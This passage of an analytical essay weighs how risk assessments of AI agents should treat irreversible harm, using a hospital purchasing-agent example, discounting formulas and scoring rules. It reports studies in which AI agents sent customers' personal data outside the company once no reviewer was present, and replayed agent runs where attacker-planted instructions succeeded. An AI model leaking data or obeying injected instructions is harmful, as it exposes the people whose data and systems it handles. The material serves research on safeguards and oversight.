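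In the model, keeping a choice open is valuable only because new information is coming. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in its guide to cost-benefit analysis, says that delay gains nothing if nobody can resolve the uncertainty. Without new information, only the first two rows of the table remain in the hospital example, and full integration is the best choice.

A pilot's results are also less reliable in practice than in the model. Suppose they point to the right answer with probability a, whichever answer that is, and the managers follow them. The pilot is then worth 44a − 16. At 80% accuracy that is about 19, still more than full integration is worth, but below about 68% full integration is the better choice. Timing matters as much as accuracy. The supplier in the earlier case raised its prices only after two years, when the other suppliers had gone. A three-month pilot would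 have measured prices and delivery times very well but given almost no information about the later increase.

Waiting can also cost more than the 6 units of income lost in the first period. The network may gain less from the agent if it expands the pilot late, for example because a favourable contract has expired. If the good outcome would then bring in less than about 17 instead of 40, the pilot loses its advantage. If the agent prevented shortages of essential drugs, delay would also leave some patients without treatment.

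### Choices of degree

Arrow, Fisher and Henry proved their result for all-or-nothing choices, or for benefits that rise in proportion to the amount developed. Epstein (1980), in *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*, showed that in other cases, people who expect to learn more should not always commit themselves less.

Epstein compared decision-makers who are equally uncertain now but expect different amounts of news before their next decision. A planner who can turn farmland into highways but not back should pave less land when more news is coming, which is the usual result. That result may not hold for a person deciding how much to save. Saving is the flexible choice because spending is irreversible. Expecting news about investment returns gives the person a reason to save more, so that they have more money to invest well. But investing better would also leave them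 better off later, which is a reason to spend more today.

Which reason wins depends on the person's relative risk aversion, a measure of how strongly they dislike risking a given share of their wealth. In Epstein's model it also governs how evenly they want to spread their spending over time. Suppose someone has 100 to spend over three periods. Savings earn no interest between the first two periods, and between the second and third they are equally likely to quadruple or to shrink to a quarter. Solving the model gives these first-period savings:

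| Relative risk aversion | Saved if no news will come | Saved if the return will be known before the second decision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 71.9 | 73.8 |
| 1 | 66.7 | 66.7 |
| 2 | 71.1 | 70.3 |

In the last row, the prospect of news makes the person keep slightly less in reserve, which is the opposite of Arrow and Fisher's effect.

Epstein found a similar ambiguity for a company that orders machines now and hires workers later, after news about the price of its product. If workers can easily replace machines, the prospect of news leads the company to order fewer machines; otherwise it may order more. Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, reply that such exceptions are rarer than they seem. They measure the flexibility of a first step by how much room it leaves for later decisions, and by that definition the usual result holds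 for the company too. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* also finds that the result holds widely, but not when people are very unwilling to shift consumption between periods, which fits the last row of the savings table.

This dispute does not affect the choice above between a pilot and full integration, because that choice is all-or-nothing, but it could affect how many of its hospitals a network decides to connect. If each hospital adds the same benefit and the same risk, the usual result still applies. If the benefits or risks grow unevenly, as they would when integrations link to one another, the managers have to analyze their own case.

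### When only use reveals the harm

In the example so far, the news arrives whatever the network does. Fisher and Hanemann concede in their 1985 paper that the argument changes if people can learn only by acting, as when an oil company may have to drill to find out whether there is oil. If only full integration could show whether integration is good, the network would not learn the answer from a pilot, and the ranking would go back to 14 against 8. Fisher and Hanemann thought such cases were not typical of environmental decisions, because biologists can study a plant without bulldozing its habitat.

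*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) assumes that society learns about the dangers of a new technology, such as AI, simply as time passes. If a disaster occurs, some of the sectors already using the technology cannot give it up. The paper suggests schools as an example, since it may be impossible to withdraw language models from secondary education even if they turn out to harm learning. The best policy in this model is to adopt the technology gradually and speed up only once a disaster looks unlikely, even if society is not averse to risk. A technology that improves faster should often be adopted more slowly, because the damage it could do grows with its abilities.

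Acemoglu and Lensman also find that companies may adopt new technology too fast, because others bear part of the damage. In the hospital example, suppose patients and taxpayers bore 40 of the 50 units of loss. Full integration would then be worth 10 + 24 − 4 = 30 to the network, against 28 for the pilot, so its managers would integrate at once, even though the pilot was better for everyone combined.

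Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, assumes instead that harm shows up only through use. If the technology is harmful, the probability of finding out in the first period equals the share of the economy that has adopted it. For example, a technology might yield 1 per period at full adoption and have a 45% chance of also doing damage of 2 per period. Without discounting, immediate full adoption is best if society can withdraw the technology. The first period brings an expected 0.1 and reveals whether the technology is harmful. The second brings an expected 0.55, because society keeps the technology only if it is harmless.

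If society cannot withdraw the technology, full adoption is worth 0.2, and adopting nothing until the second period is worth 0.1. The best plan, worth 0.27, is to start with about 61% of the economy. That share is large enough to have a good chance of exposing the harm, but it still limits the damage if the harm is real. The exact figure means little because real harms don't appear in simple proportion to adoption. But the model shows that irreversibility can justify a limited start even when waiting alone teaches nothing.

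Gans's assumption seems closer to the truth for the slow changes that environment-shaping AI produces. A laboratory test can expose a faulty price comparison, but it can hardly show whether buyers will have lost their skills in two years. If a neighbouring network integrated its agent last year, however, managers will learn from its experience whether or not they integrate their own, so Arrow and Fisher's reasoning applies to them. It cannot apply in the same way to a whole country's hospitals, because some must adopt before any can learn from the results. Staggered adoption would let later hospitals learn from earlier ones, but only if it is slow enough for the harm to appear.

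The pilot may also become hard to reverse if other hospitals start to build on the agent's records before anyone has decided to extend the pilot. Let q be the probability that the network has lost its freedom to choose by the time the news arrives. If it has, its second-period outcome is the same as with full integration, good or bad, so the pilot is worth 28 − 20q. This stays above 14 until q reaches 0.7. With q at 0.3, the pilot is worth 22, and the network could justify spending up to 6 units, or $600,000, on keeping its buyers in practice and its old records usable.

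## Does reversibility need its own axis?

Quasi-option value belongs to a choice that someone has yet to make. An assessor filling in a risk register has a narrower problem, which is where to record that a harm would be hard to undo. One answer is to add a reversibility axis beside magnitude and likelihood. The case for it has four premises:

1. Two harms can have the same magnitude and likelihood but differ in reversibility.
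2. The difference affects how urgent the harms are, or what anyone should do about them.
3. Ratings of severity and likelihood do not already reflect it.
4. Adding an axis would work better than improving the definition of severity.

Almost everyone accepts that it matters whether people can undo a harm. They mostly disagree about whether severity ratings already account for reversibility, and whether a separate axis would distort decisions.

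### Changing reversibility and nothing else

In *AURA-Eval*, Shang, Androna and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI agents adapt when a task becomes riskier. They took 157 records of agents using tools and had language models write variations, many of them meant to change one feature of the risk, such as intensity of harm or reversibility. They kept a variation only if language-model reviewers agreed that the intended feature had changed and the others had not.

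This suggests that a rater can hold a harm's intensity fixed and vary its reversibility. But this works because Shang and colleagues define intensity as the harmfulness of an action's direct output, such as the amount of money an agent transfers, and leave out later effects. If a rater instead added up all the harm from a transfer over the following years, making the transfer irreversible would raise the total, because the loss would last longer. Two harms can therefore match in magnitude and differ in reversibility as long as magnitude excludes duration. A critic can accept this and still argue that severity should cover the total harm.

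### The redundancy objection

The critic argues that undoing a harm only shortens it. A shorter harm is a smaller one, so reversibility affects severity only by changing the total harm, which a good severity rating should measure anyway.

A formula makes this exact. Suppose a harm costs its victims h each year until someone restores them. Let r be the yearly chance of restoration, treated as a continuous rate, so that the average wait is 1/r years. Let d be the discount rate, which reduces the weight of later harm. The chance that the harm is still going on after t years is e^(−rt), and discounting multiplies the harm at that time by e^(−dt). Adding up h × e^(−(d + r)t) over all future years gives the expected total:

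H = h/(d + r)

With h = 10, the totals are:

| Discount rate | r = 1 (average wait of one year) | r = 0.1 (ten years) | r = 0 (never) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 9.9 | 91 | 1,000 |
| 3% | 9.7 | 77 | 333 |
| 5% | 9.5 | 67 | 200 |

At a discount rate of 3%, the irreversible harm is 34 times as large as the one that takes a year to undo, although both do 10 units of damage a year. Adding up the discounted damage over time shows this difference without a separate reversibility axis.

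*The Significance, Persistence, Contingency Framework* (MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder, 2022) treats value in the same way, multiplying the average value per unit of time of any feature of the world, from a headache to the prevalence of QWERTY keyboards, by how long it lasts. If d is zero, H is this product, h × 1/r. The framework also considers how much of the duration depends on the event in question. Suppose an agent leaves the hospital network tied to one supplier for ten years, but without the agent, another system would have tied it down for six. Only four of the ten years are due to the agent, so at 10 units a year the harm it caused is 40, not 100. A reversibility rating would not capture this difference, because the ten-year lock-in is equally hard to undo whether or not another system would have caused part of it.

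Sunstein also states this objection, though he goes on to look for something more distinctive in irreversibility. He writes that, at first glance, irreversibility matters only because it is connected to magnitude, as "a kind of amplifier". Pollution that kills 200 people is worse than pollution that makes 200 people ill, and it seems enough to say that the harm is greater.

The objection also works for the hospital network's two harms. Suppose the supplier's price rise costs $2 million a year and the network would need four years on average to free itself, so r is 0.25. At a 3% discount rate, the expected total is 2/0.28, or about $7.1 million. The software fault also costs $2 million, but the network gets the money back and loses little beyond staff time on the claim. An assessor who rated total harm would rank the price rise first without an extra axis.

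### Why the total is hard to estimate

The objection is correct as accounting, but the result then depends entirely on r, which assessors seldom know and which may not stay constant.

Suppose an assessor thinks a harm is equally likely to take a year to undo (r = 1) or to be permanent (r = 0). The expected total is the average of 9.7 and 333, or about 171. If the assessor first averaged the two rates to 0.5, the total would be 10/0.53, or about 19, which is roughly a ninth of the expected total. Even a small chance that a harm is permanent can account for most of its expected total.

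Lock-in makes r fall over time. If r is 0.5 for two years and zero afterwards, the expected total is about 128. An assessor who measured r in the first month and assumed it would stay the same would again get 19. r can also rise. Sunstein mentions the argument that future generations will be richer and know more, so they may be able to repair damage that people today cannot.

The formula also leaves out what restoration costs. If undoing the harm costs 50, the total for r = 1 rises from 9.7 to about 58. As the table shows, the discount rate hardly affects the total for harms that people undo quickly, but lowering it from 5% to 1% raises the total for a permanent harm from 200 to 1,000. Two assessors who agree on every fact about a permanent harm could therefore differ fivefold.

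These are good reasons to record r, who would do the restoring, and how the rate might change, but they don't show that reversibility should be counted again when the total already includes it.

### Irreversibility as a probability

Another way to avoid a separate axis is to move irreversibility into likelihood. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, consider catastrophes that could end in human extinction, permanent collapse of civilisation or permanent loss of human influence over the future. They define irreversibility as the probability of reaching at least one of these endpoints, given that a catastrophe has occurred:

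I = P(permanent endpoint | catastrophe)

P(catastrophe and permanent endpoint) = P(catastrophe) × I

If a catastrophe has a probability of 10% and one catastrophe in ten leads to a permanent endpoint, the probability of both is 1%. The hospital network could similarly split the price rise into two entries in its register, one for a rise it escapes within three years and one for a rise it does not. Each entry would have its own severity and likelihood, and neither would need a reversibility rating.

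This works well when the permanent outcome is clearly different from the temporary one, as extinction is, but less well for matters of degree. A network that escaped after one month would share an entry with one that escaped after 35 months, while one that took 37 months would go in the other entry. Sienicki and Sienicki say that an assessment that measures failure to recover by a certain date should report exactly that, because calling the loss permanent requires explaining why every realistic route to recovery would stay closed.

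They also warn against judging a safeguard by I alone. Suppose the 10% chance of catastrophe consists of a 9% chance of a recoverable catastrophe and a 1% chance of an unrecoverable one. A safeguard cuts the first to 1% and the second to 0.5%. The chance of an unrecoverable catastrophe has halved, but I has risen from 10% to 33% because the chance of a recoverable one fell by a larger proportion. An organisation with a separate reversibility axis could make the same mistake if it treated a worse score on that axis as a sign that the safeguard had failed.

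The product P(catastrophe) × I also leaves out permanent outcomes that occur without a catastrophe. Sienicki and Sienicki add a separate term for these, because people could gradually delegate away their influence while remaining alive and even prosperous. Most harm from environment-shaping AI would belong in that term. The hospital network depended on its agent well before the supplier raised prices, so an assessor who estimated the chance of recovery starting from the price rise would have started too late.

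### What the usual ratings measure

Defenders of a separate axis can reply that the redundancy objection describes an ideal severity rating, while many ratings in use record how bad a harm is at its worst or how much it costs over a fixed period. On the health-service matrix, the hospital network's two harms both rated as moderate because each cost the same share of one year's budget. The framework in *AI Harmonics* uses only how the affected groups rank by severity, so a gap as large as that between 9.7 and 333 could count as a single step.

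The critic can answer that organisations should fix their severity scales, and in principle that would be enough. In practice, there is still a case for showing the recovery estimate as a separate figure, even if it then feeds into severity. If an assessor enters only one number for total harm, a colleague who knows about an offsite backup can't see the guess about recovery that produced most of that number, and so can't correct it.

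Ratings also leave out quasi-option value, which came to 20 units in the pilot example. In *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, Sunstein (2006) turns this idea into a rule for regulators, the Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle. When a harm is irreversible and regulators lack information about its size and likelihood, they should in effect buy an option to prevent it later.

Option value is a good reason to pay attention to irreversibility but a poor reason to give it an axis on a chart of harms, because option value depends on the decision being made. Two hospital networks could face the same possible price rise, with the same prospects of recovery. If one could learn from a neighbour's results by waiting and the other would learn nothing, only the first gains from delay. No rating of the price rise can show that difference. A reversibility rating could still prompt the managers to stop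 and do the fuller analysis.

A US legal dispute shows why the prompt has to come early. The National Environmental Policy Act requires federal agencies to study a project's environmental effects before committing to it. In 1989 Stephen Breyer, then an appeals court judge, considered the harm an agency does by going ahead without a proper study. As Sunstein recounts, Breyer pointed to the psychology of officials, who are less likely to tear down a nearly complete project than one that has just started. Even an accurate study may therefore change nothing if it comes late. The same could happen if a hospital reviewed its purchasing agent only after the hundredth integration.

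### Harms that only prevention can reach

A stronger argument for separate treatment is that irreversible harms call for different safeguards. At a 3% discount rate, a harm of 10 a year with r = 0.1 has an expected total of 77, and so does a harm of 2.3 a year that nobody can ever undo. Doubling the chance of restoration cuts the first total to 43 but leaves the second unchanged, because its chance of restoration is zero. A manager who saw only the two original totals could not tell that a recovery plan would be worth paying for in the first case and useless in the second.

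Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, give this idea a mathematical form. They work at the US Federal Reserve and adapt the way banks estimate loan losses to AI agents that act on a firm's behalf. For ordinary harms they make reversibility part of severity:

Severity = magnitude × (1 − recoverability)

Recoverability is the chance of detecting the harm multiplied by the share of it that the firm can then repair. If an agent sends $100,000 to the wrong account and the firm has a 90% chance of noticing in time to recover 80% of the money, recoverability is 0.72 and severity is $28,000.

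For irreversible harms they prove that a firm may have no substitute for prevention. The proof uses four assumptions:

- Total harm is a sum of separate contributions, and safeguards shrink each of them by a known proportion.
- More review or better means of reversal shrinks recoverable harm exponentially towards zero.
- Only prevention, meaning that the firm makes an action impossible, reduces irreversible harm. Review and reversal have no effect on it, and each irreversible event costs at least some amount θ.
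- The firm judges risk by expected shortfall, the average loss across the worst outcomes, and considers a limited set of possible attackers.

In their illustration, the firm wants the average loss in the worst 1% of an agent's working sessions to stay below $2,500. Irreversible events cost at least $50,000 and occur in about 0.59% of sessions. They therefore make up at least 59% of the worst 1%, and the average loss there is at least 0.59 × $50,000, or nearly $30,000. Even unlimited review and reversal can remove only the recoverable losses, so the firm can't meet its target without preventing irreversible events. In a simulation with more realistic losses, the average that review and reversal couldn't remove was about $148,000. Prevention would have to eliminate more than 98% of the irreversible harm to bring that down to $2,500.

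Nagaraj and Lee's result depends mainly on the third assumption. Reversal by definition cannot help with irreversible harm, but review can if a person checks the action before it happens. Nagaraj and Lee acknowledge that their result requires assuming otherwise, and in a separate simulation they let reviewers block 90% of the harmful actions they examine. Enough review then brought irreversible events below the firm's limit of one per 1,000 sessions, but about 6.6 per 10,000 still occurred, which would mean 660 a year for a firm with a million sessions a year. This suggests that imperfect review still lets some harmful events through, and that a rate considered routine for reversible events may be unacceptable for irreversible ones.

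Agents seem to rely on that kind of check. When Shang and colleagues removed the chance for someone to review an action before it took effect, 45 of 86 cases that the models had handled safely became unsafe. In one case, models that had refrained from sending customers' personal data outside the company sent it once the user had authorised sharing in advance and was no longer available.

The very worst harms are also worth preventing in advance because, as *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) points out, humanity could not learn from an existential catastrophe and build better safeguards afterward. Most safety engineering improves by studying accidents, which requires survivors. This argument weakens quickly for less severe harms, since every other hospital, for example, can learn something from one hospital's permanent loss.

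The theorem is also harder to apply to slow lock-in, because it concerns single events with losses of at least θ. The purchasing agent added 100 integrations, none of which would have crossed any sensible threshold. A firm can more easily forbid an agent from making irrevocable payments than from becoming useful to other departments, although it could cap the number of systems the agent connects to.

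### Losing the remedy

So far irreversibility has mattered because of its effect on total harm or on the choice of safeguards. Some people think it also wrongs the victims, because nobody can put things right for them. Courts take a related view when asked to halt an activity before a trial. The claimant generally has to show that harm before the verdict would be irreparable, since otherwise the court can award money afterwards. Sunstein (2018), in *Irreparability as Irreversibility*, adds that a partial repair may not be enough, and that outsiders may never know whether it is.

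In his earlier essay on environmental harm, Sunstein uses "incommensurability" to mean that people do not value a species or a friend in the way they value money. They still make trade-offs, and will pay only so much to save the species or visit the friend. He says that this way of understanding irreversibility "does not suggest any particular approach". It gives an assessor a reason to describe what people would lose, but scoring the loss from 1 to 5 would discard the differences in how people value things, which the idea is meant to protect.

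How much the loss of a remedy should count also depends on one's moral theory. Khan and Prithula find disagreement among the eleven theories they compare. For a utilitarian, irreversible harm matters more because its effects last, so the redundancy objection applies. In rights-based ethics, reversibility is a minor factor, because violating someone's rights is wrong even if the violator later makes amends. The ethics of care treats irreversibility as important in itself, because some harms damage trust and relationships beyond repair. An organisation that adds an axis for this reason is taking a moral position and should state that position openly.

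Khan and Prithula also say that irreversibility rules out compensation. That goes too far, since a family can receive compensation for a death.

### Counting the same thing twice

Adding a reversibility axis can make ratings worse if severity already includes duration. Khan and Prithula treat irreversibility and duration as separate factors, and say that a harm's ethical score rises sharply when it is both long-lasting and irreversible. But their duration categories already refer to recovery. Short-term harms have "high recovery potential", medium-term ones are "possibly reversible", and long-term ones last for generations or permanently. A permanent harm therefore scores badly on both factors for much the same reason.

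The framework of harm cited in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) has eleven dimensions, including level of severity, timeframe and reversibility. Listing these separately is fine for describing a harm, but adding or multiplying their scores can count permanence twice. In the earlier table, the permanent harm was already 34 times as large as the one that took a year to undo. An assessor who then tripled it for being irreversible would make it 103 times as large without having learned anything new about it.

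Duration and reversibility can still differ. A common cold, for example, has no cure but soon passes on its own. The two overlap heavily only when a harm would last unless someone acted. For these harms, which include most cases of lock-in, an assessor should count recovery time under either duration or reversibility, but not both.

### Irreversible losses on both sides

A reversibility axis could also bias decisions towards leaving things as they are. Sunstein (2018) describes the precautionary principle for irreversible harm as a willingness to pay extra to "freeze the status quo" while waiting for more information. That is sensible if the status quo is harmless. But if patients are dying because hospitals run out of drugs, and a purchasing agent would prevent some of the shortages, then waiting a year leads to deaths that are also irreversible.

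Sunstein points out that every option in a decision may carry irreversible losses. Greenhouse gases stay in the atmosphere for centuries, but money spent on cutting emissions can't be recovered either, and a country that replaces coal with nuclear power takes on other irreversible risks. In an American court dispute over a logging road, an order to close the road would have protected the forest from logging, but it would also have stopped workers from removing diseased trees, and the infection could have spread through national forests.

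In 1987 the US Supreme Court rejected a general presumption that environmental damage is irreparable, and told courts to weigh the harms on both sides as they do in other cases. It added that environmental injury is often permanent or at least long-lasting, so the balance will usually favour protection where such injury is likely. Risk assessors could copy this approach by rating how reversible the effects would be both of using the AI system and of doing without it, and treating neither rating as decisive.

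This answers the charge of bias only if someone records the harms of going without a system as well as the harms of using it, and risk registers normally list only the harms of using it. A reversibility axis added to such a register would favor caution, whatever its designers intended. The burden of caution may also fall on the people least able to bear it, a possibility Sunstein raises about poor countries and climate policy. A rich hospital could probably keep both its buyers and its agent for a few years, while a poor one might have to choose between them.

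### Changes that ought to last

Some changes are valuable because they are hard to undo. The World Health Organization declared smallpox eradicated in 1980, and eradication lasts because no infected person is left to start an outbreak. The intended permanence of this result was no reason to rate the vaccination campaign as more dangerous. In the formula, a benefit of 10 a year is worth 9.7 if it lasts about a year and 333 if it lasts forever, so permanence magnifies good and bad effects by the same factor.

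People also sometimes give up flexibility on purpose. Sunstein calls the advantage precommitment value, and mentions Ulysses, who had himself tied to the mast so that he could not follow the Sirens' song. A constitution works in a similar way. The hospital network might adopt a binding rule that a fifth of its orders must go to a second supplier, so that neither a manager under pressure nor an agent minimising cost could drop that supplier. The rule would be hard to reverse, but it would preserve the more important choice between suppliers.

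An axis should therefore apply only to effects already judged harmful, and a permanent change that does no damage should score zero. But assessors can't always tell at the time whether a change is harmful. In its sixth month, the purchasing agent's takeover of ordering looked like an efficiency gain, so an assessor who exempted good changes from the reversibility rating would have exempted it. Smallpox was a much safer case, because people had known for centuries what the disease did. The less assessors know about a change, the more reason they have to record how hard it would be to undo, even if it looks like an improvement.

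### No axis, part of severity, or a full axis

The arguments leave three defensible positions, which depend on different facts about how an organisation makes decisions.

| Position | What has to be true |
| --- | --- |
| No axis | Severity measures total harm over time, with a realistic estimate of recovery that falls as lock-in grows. Whoever makes the decision also considers what they could do after learning more. Losing a remedy has no moral weight of its own. |
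| A sub-component of severity | Assessors can judge a harm's intensity but tend to overlook how long recovery would take. Total harm should still determine the ranking. The rule for combining the two counts duration only once. |
| A full axis | Harms with the same total can still need different responses or deserve different priority. The people who read the rating act on that difference. They also rate the irreversible losses from not using the system. |

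In theory, it is best not to give reversibility its own axis, and a government department with economists and a year for the work might manage without one. Most organisations that fill in a risk matrix do not estimate recovery rates, so without a separate axis they would usually leave reversibility out.

Making reversibility a sub-component of severity fits the redundancy objection best, because it only corrects the rating for the duration that assessors overlook. It seems the right default for ranking harms, but a combined score hides which harms need prevention and which need a recovery plan.

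A full axis would show that, which is the best argument for having one. But an organisation could record reversibility for choosing safeguards without counting it twice when ranking harms. Justifying a full axis for ranking as well would require showing either that losing a remedy is bad apart from prolonging the harm, or that assessors who rate reversibility separately make better decisions. The first claim depends on a contested moral view. An experiment could settle the second, for instance by giving two groups of assessors the same cases, one group with the extra axis and one without, and comparing their choices with what later happened.

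## Ways of putting reversibility into a score

An organisation that rates reversibility still has to choose how the rating affects the final score. HUDERIA, for example, leaves that choice to its users. The organisation could leave the rating out of the score, average it with magnitude, or count whichever of the two is worse. It could also use the rating as a gate, requiring advance approval for any action that risks a harm too hard to undo.

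In this hypothetical example, the hospital network's assessor rates three harms from 1 to 5 for magnitude, likelihood and irreversibility. An irreversibility of 1 means the network can easily undo the harm, and 5 means nobody can undo it. The gate requires approval when magnitude is at least 3 and irreversibility is at least 4.

| Harm | Magnitude, likelihood, irreversibility | Left out | Averaged | Worse of the two | Gate |
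| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The agent places a wrong bulk order | 4, 3, 1 | 4 × 3 = 12 | 2.5 × 3 = 7.5 | 4 × 3 = 12 | No approval |
| The network depends on one supplier | 3, 3, 4 | 3 × 3 = 9 | 3.5 × 3 = 10.5 | 4 × 3 = 12 | Approval needed |
| Staff cannot buy without the agent | 2, 4, 4 | 2 × 4 = 8 | 3 × 4 = 12 | 4 × 4 = 16 | No approval |

The wrong order has the highest magnitude, but the supplier will take the goods back. It ranks first when the assessor ignores irreversibility and last when the assessor includes it in the average. Including it moves the staff's lost ability to buy from last to first, but that harm does not trigger the gate.

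### Why the ranking changes

Averaging magnitude and irreversibility gives each half the weight in severity. If irreversibility instead has weight w, severity is (1 − w) × magnitude + w × irreversibility, and the three scores are 12 − 9w, 9 + 3w and 8 + 8w. The wrong order is rated most severe when w is below about 0.24, and the original ranking is fully reversed when w is above 0.25. An assessor would therefore tell the managers to deal with the wrong order first if the weight were one-fifth, but to start with the staff's skills if it were one-third. The ratings provide no basis for preferring either weight.

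Averaging also lets a low rating offset a high one. A three-day power cut across a whole region, with a magnitude of 5 and an irreversibility of 1, might get the same average of 3 as a lost wisdom tooth, with a magnitude of 1 and an irreversibility of 5.

Taking the worse of the two ratings prevents this, because easy reversal can never lower a score. But it gives the wisdom tooth a severity of 5, the same as a permanent catastrophe. Making an irreversible harm smaller also doesn't lower its score. If the network kept one buyer in practice, cutting the magnitude of the staff's lost skills from 2 to 1, the score would still be 16. The first two harms also tie at 12 for opposite reasons, so a manager who saw only the scores could not tell which needs a refund procedure and which needs a second supplier.

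One fix is to let irreversibility raise severity by at most one level, as the US military standard does for significant environmental damage. The wisdom tooth then gets a 2, which seems about right, but the hospital's three harms all get the same score of 12.

The assessor could also multiply by irreversibility. Xu, Dai and colleagues do this in a formula for pricing insurance against the mistakes of AI agents, which they set out in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026). They score each action as

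r = α × (weighted sum of the other factors)

where α is the action's irreversibility and the other factors include how widely its effects could spread and how uncertain they are. An action that only reads data has an α of zero, so it scores zero. When Xu and colleagues removed α, the rank correlation they used to check the scores fell from 0.948 to 0.751, a bigger drop than for the other factors they report. This is partly built in, since a factor that multiplies everything else will usually affect the ranking more than one inside the sum.

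Multiplying the hospital's three ratings for each harm gives 12, 36 and 32, which puts dependence on the supplier first. Each of the three harms therefore comes first under at least one reasonable-looking rule. If the magnitude rating already covers how long a harm lasts, every rule that includes irreversibility in the score counts duration twice.

### What a gate costs

With a gate, assessors don't have to choose a weight for irreversibility, because a low rating for likelihood or cost cannot offset it. A gate also fits the strongest argument for treating irreversible harms separately, which is that only prevention works on them. But a gate does not rank cases, so an organisation still needs a score to divide its budget. Small differences in ratings near the threshold can also change the result. The staff's lost skills fall one point of magnitude short of the gate, and the supplier case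 would fall short too if the assessor rated its irreversibility 3.

Waghmare and Sufi propose a graded gate for the actions of AI agents:

| Class | Meaning | Suggested rule for the agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| R0 | The action changes nothing outside the agent | Act freely |
| R1 | Whoever takes the action can restore the earlier state exactly | Act, then report it |
| R2 | A known further step leads to an acceptable equivalent at a limited cost | Ask first, or spend from an approved budget |
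| R3 | Recovery needs a human, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask every time |
| R4 | Nobody can undo the action or compensate for it | Never act alone |

They estimated how often such a gate would interrupt people by replaying 2,158 recorded runs of AI agents, including some in which attackers had planted instructions. In the 1,209 runs without an attack, requiring approval for classes R2 to R4 would have caused 1,904 interruptions, or about 1.6 per run. A cruder rule based on whether an action reads or changes data would have caused 1,895, so grading reversibility did not reduce the interruptions.

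Waghmare and Sufi could link each of 29 successful attacks to a specific action. The graded gate would have paused for confirmation before all 29, compared with 18 for the cruder rule. All of the difference comes from treating a visit to a web page as a possible data leak. A third rule, which required confirmation only for actions that looked highly severe, would have produced 1,087 requests but caught only 9 of the 29 attacks. Nobody answered these requests, so the replay cannot show whether people would have read them carefully.

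Xu and colleagues suggest setting the threshold so that a review is required when the loss it is expected to prevent is at least as large as its cost. If checking an order takes $50 of a manager's time and prevents an expected loss of $20, the agent should go ahead without asking.

### The Rapid Impact Assessment Matrix

Environmental assessors have been scoring reversibility for decades. Pastakia and Jensen (1998), in *The Rapid Impact Assessment Matrix (RIAM) for EIA*, describe a method that gives each effect of a project an environmental score (ES):

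ES = (A1 × A2) × (B1 + B2 + B3)

- A1 is importance, from 0 (none) through 1 (local) to 4 (national or international).
- A2 is magnitude, from −3 (major harm) to +3 (major benefit).
- B1 is permanence, B2 is reversibility and B3 is accumulation. Each is 1 if it does not apply, 2 for an effect that is temporary, reversible or single, and 3 for one that is permanent, irreversible or cumulative.

Pastakia and Jensen add the B scores instead of multiplying them so that no single one can dominate the total score. When all three apply, their sum runs from 6 to 9. Rating an effect irreversible instead of reversible therefore changes its total score by at most a sixth, whereas rating its magnitude −2 instead of −1 doubles the total.

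They tested the method on a planned landfill for coal ash on the Danish coast at Esbjerg. If the operator built it without drainage, pollutants would leach into the sea. The assessors gave this effect an importance of 2, a magnitude of −3 and a 3 on each of the three B criteria, for a score of 2 × −3 × 9 = −54. Because the scores are not very precise, the method sorts them into bands, and −54 falls in the band for significant negative effects (−36 to −71). If the leaching had been temporary, reversible and non-cumulative, the score would have been 2 × −3 × 6 = −36, still in the same band. Leaching into groundwater scored −18, and the same change would have made it −12, also without changing its band.

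Reversibility therefore has little effect on a RIAM score, even though it has its own column. RIAM also has no term for likelihood. The column is still useful as a record, because it shows later readers which effects the assessor thought were irreversible. Pastakia and Jensen complain that older scoring systems hid the assessor's reasons behind a single number. Permanence and irreversibility can also differ in practice. The Esbjerg assessors, for example, rated leaching from the old landfill into the new one as permanent but reversible.

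A rating guide from SPREP (2024), the Pacific islands' environment programme, instead combines duration and reversibility into one score. This avoids counting permanence twice, but the assessor cannot show that a long-lasting effect would be easy to end.

### Arithmetic on ranks

The 1 to 5 ratings are ordinal, meaning they rank harms without measuring how far apart the harms are. A magnitude of 4 is worse than a 2 but not necessarily twice as bad. Adding or multiplying such ratings treats them as measurements.

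The choice of numbers can then determine the ranking. Suppose the network's finance team points out that each level of magnitude is twice as bad as the one below, and relabels the levels 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16. The three harms still rank the same on magnitude, but their averaged scores change from 7.5, 10.5 and 12 to 13.5, 12 and 12. The wrong order now has the highest score instead of the lowest, although nobody has learned anything new about it. Doubling isn't an extreme assumption, since the categories of financial loss in the US military standard rise tenfold at each step. A gate doesn't have this problem, because any relabelling that keeps the levels in order leaves the same harms above the threshold.

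Ordinary risk matrices, which leave irreversibility out, have the same problem. In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008), Louis Anthony Cox examined their mathematics and found that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, for example fewer than 10%. Such a matrix can give the same rating to risks of very different sizes, and a higher rating to the smaller of two risks.

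As a hypothetical example of the second error, suppose level 3 on the severity scale covers losses from $1 million to $10 million, level 4 covers losses from $10 million to $100 million, and level 3 on the likelihood scale covers probabilities from 10% to 50%. A 45% chance of losing $9 million scores 3 × 3 = 9, and a 12% chance of losing $11 million scores 4 × 3 = 12. The second risk ranks higher even though its expected loss is smaller, at about $1.3 million compared with about $4.1 million for the first.

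Cox warns that a risk matrix can do worse than chance when more frequent harms tend to be less severe. This pattern is common, and it may apply to irreversible harms in particular if organisations already take care to prevent them. He also found little research on whether matrices improve decisions, and recommends using them only with caution and with an explanation of the judgements behind them.

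*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) builds on this work and argues for replacing the ratings with ranges of real quantities and probability distributions. *AI Harmonics* instead argues that precise severity scores for AI harms are often arbitrary, so it is safer to use only their order and assume nothing about the distances between them.

The second view is persuasive for harms such as humiliation or lost trust, but recovery often has a price and a duration. Suppose the network estimates the three harms like this:

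| Harm | Chance | Cost if it happens | Expected loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong bulk order | 30% | $100,000 after the refund | $30,000 |
| Dependence on one supplier | 30% | $80,000 a month for 24 months, plus $500,000 to end it | $726,000 |
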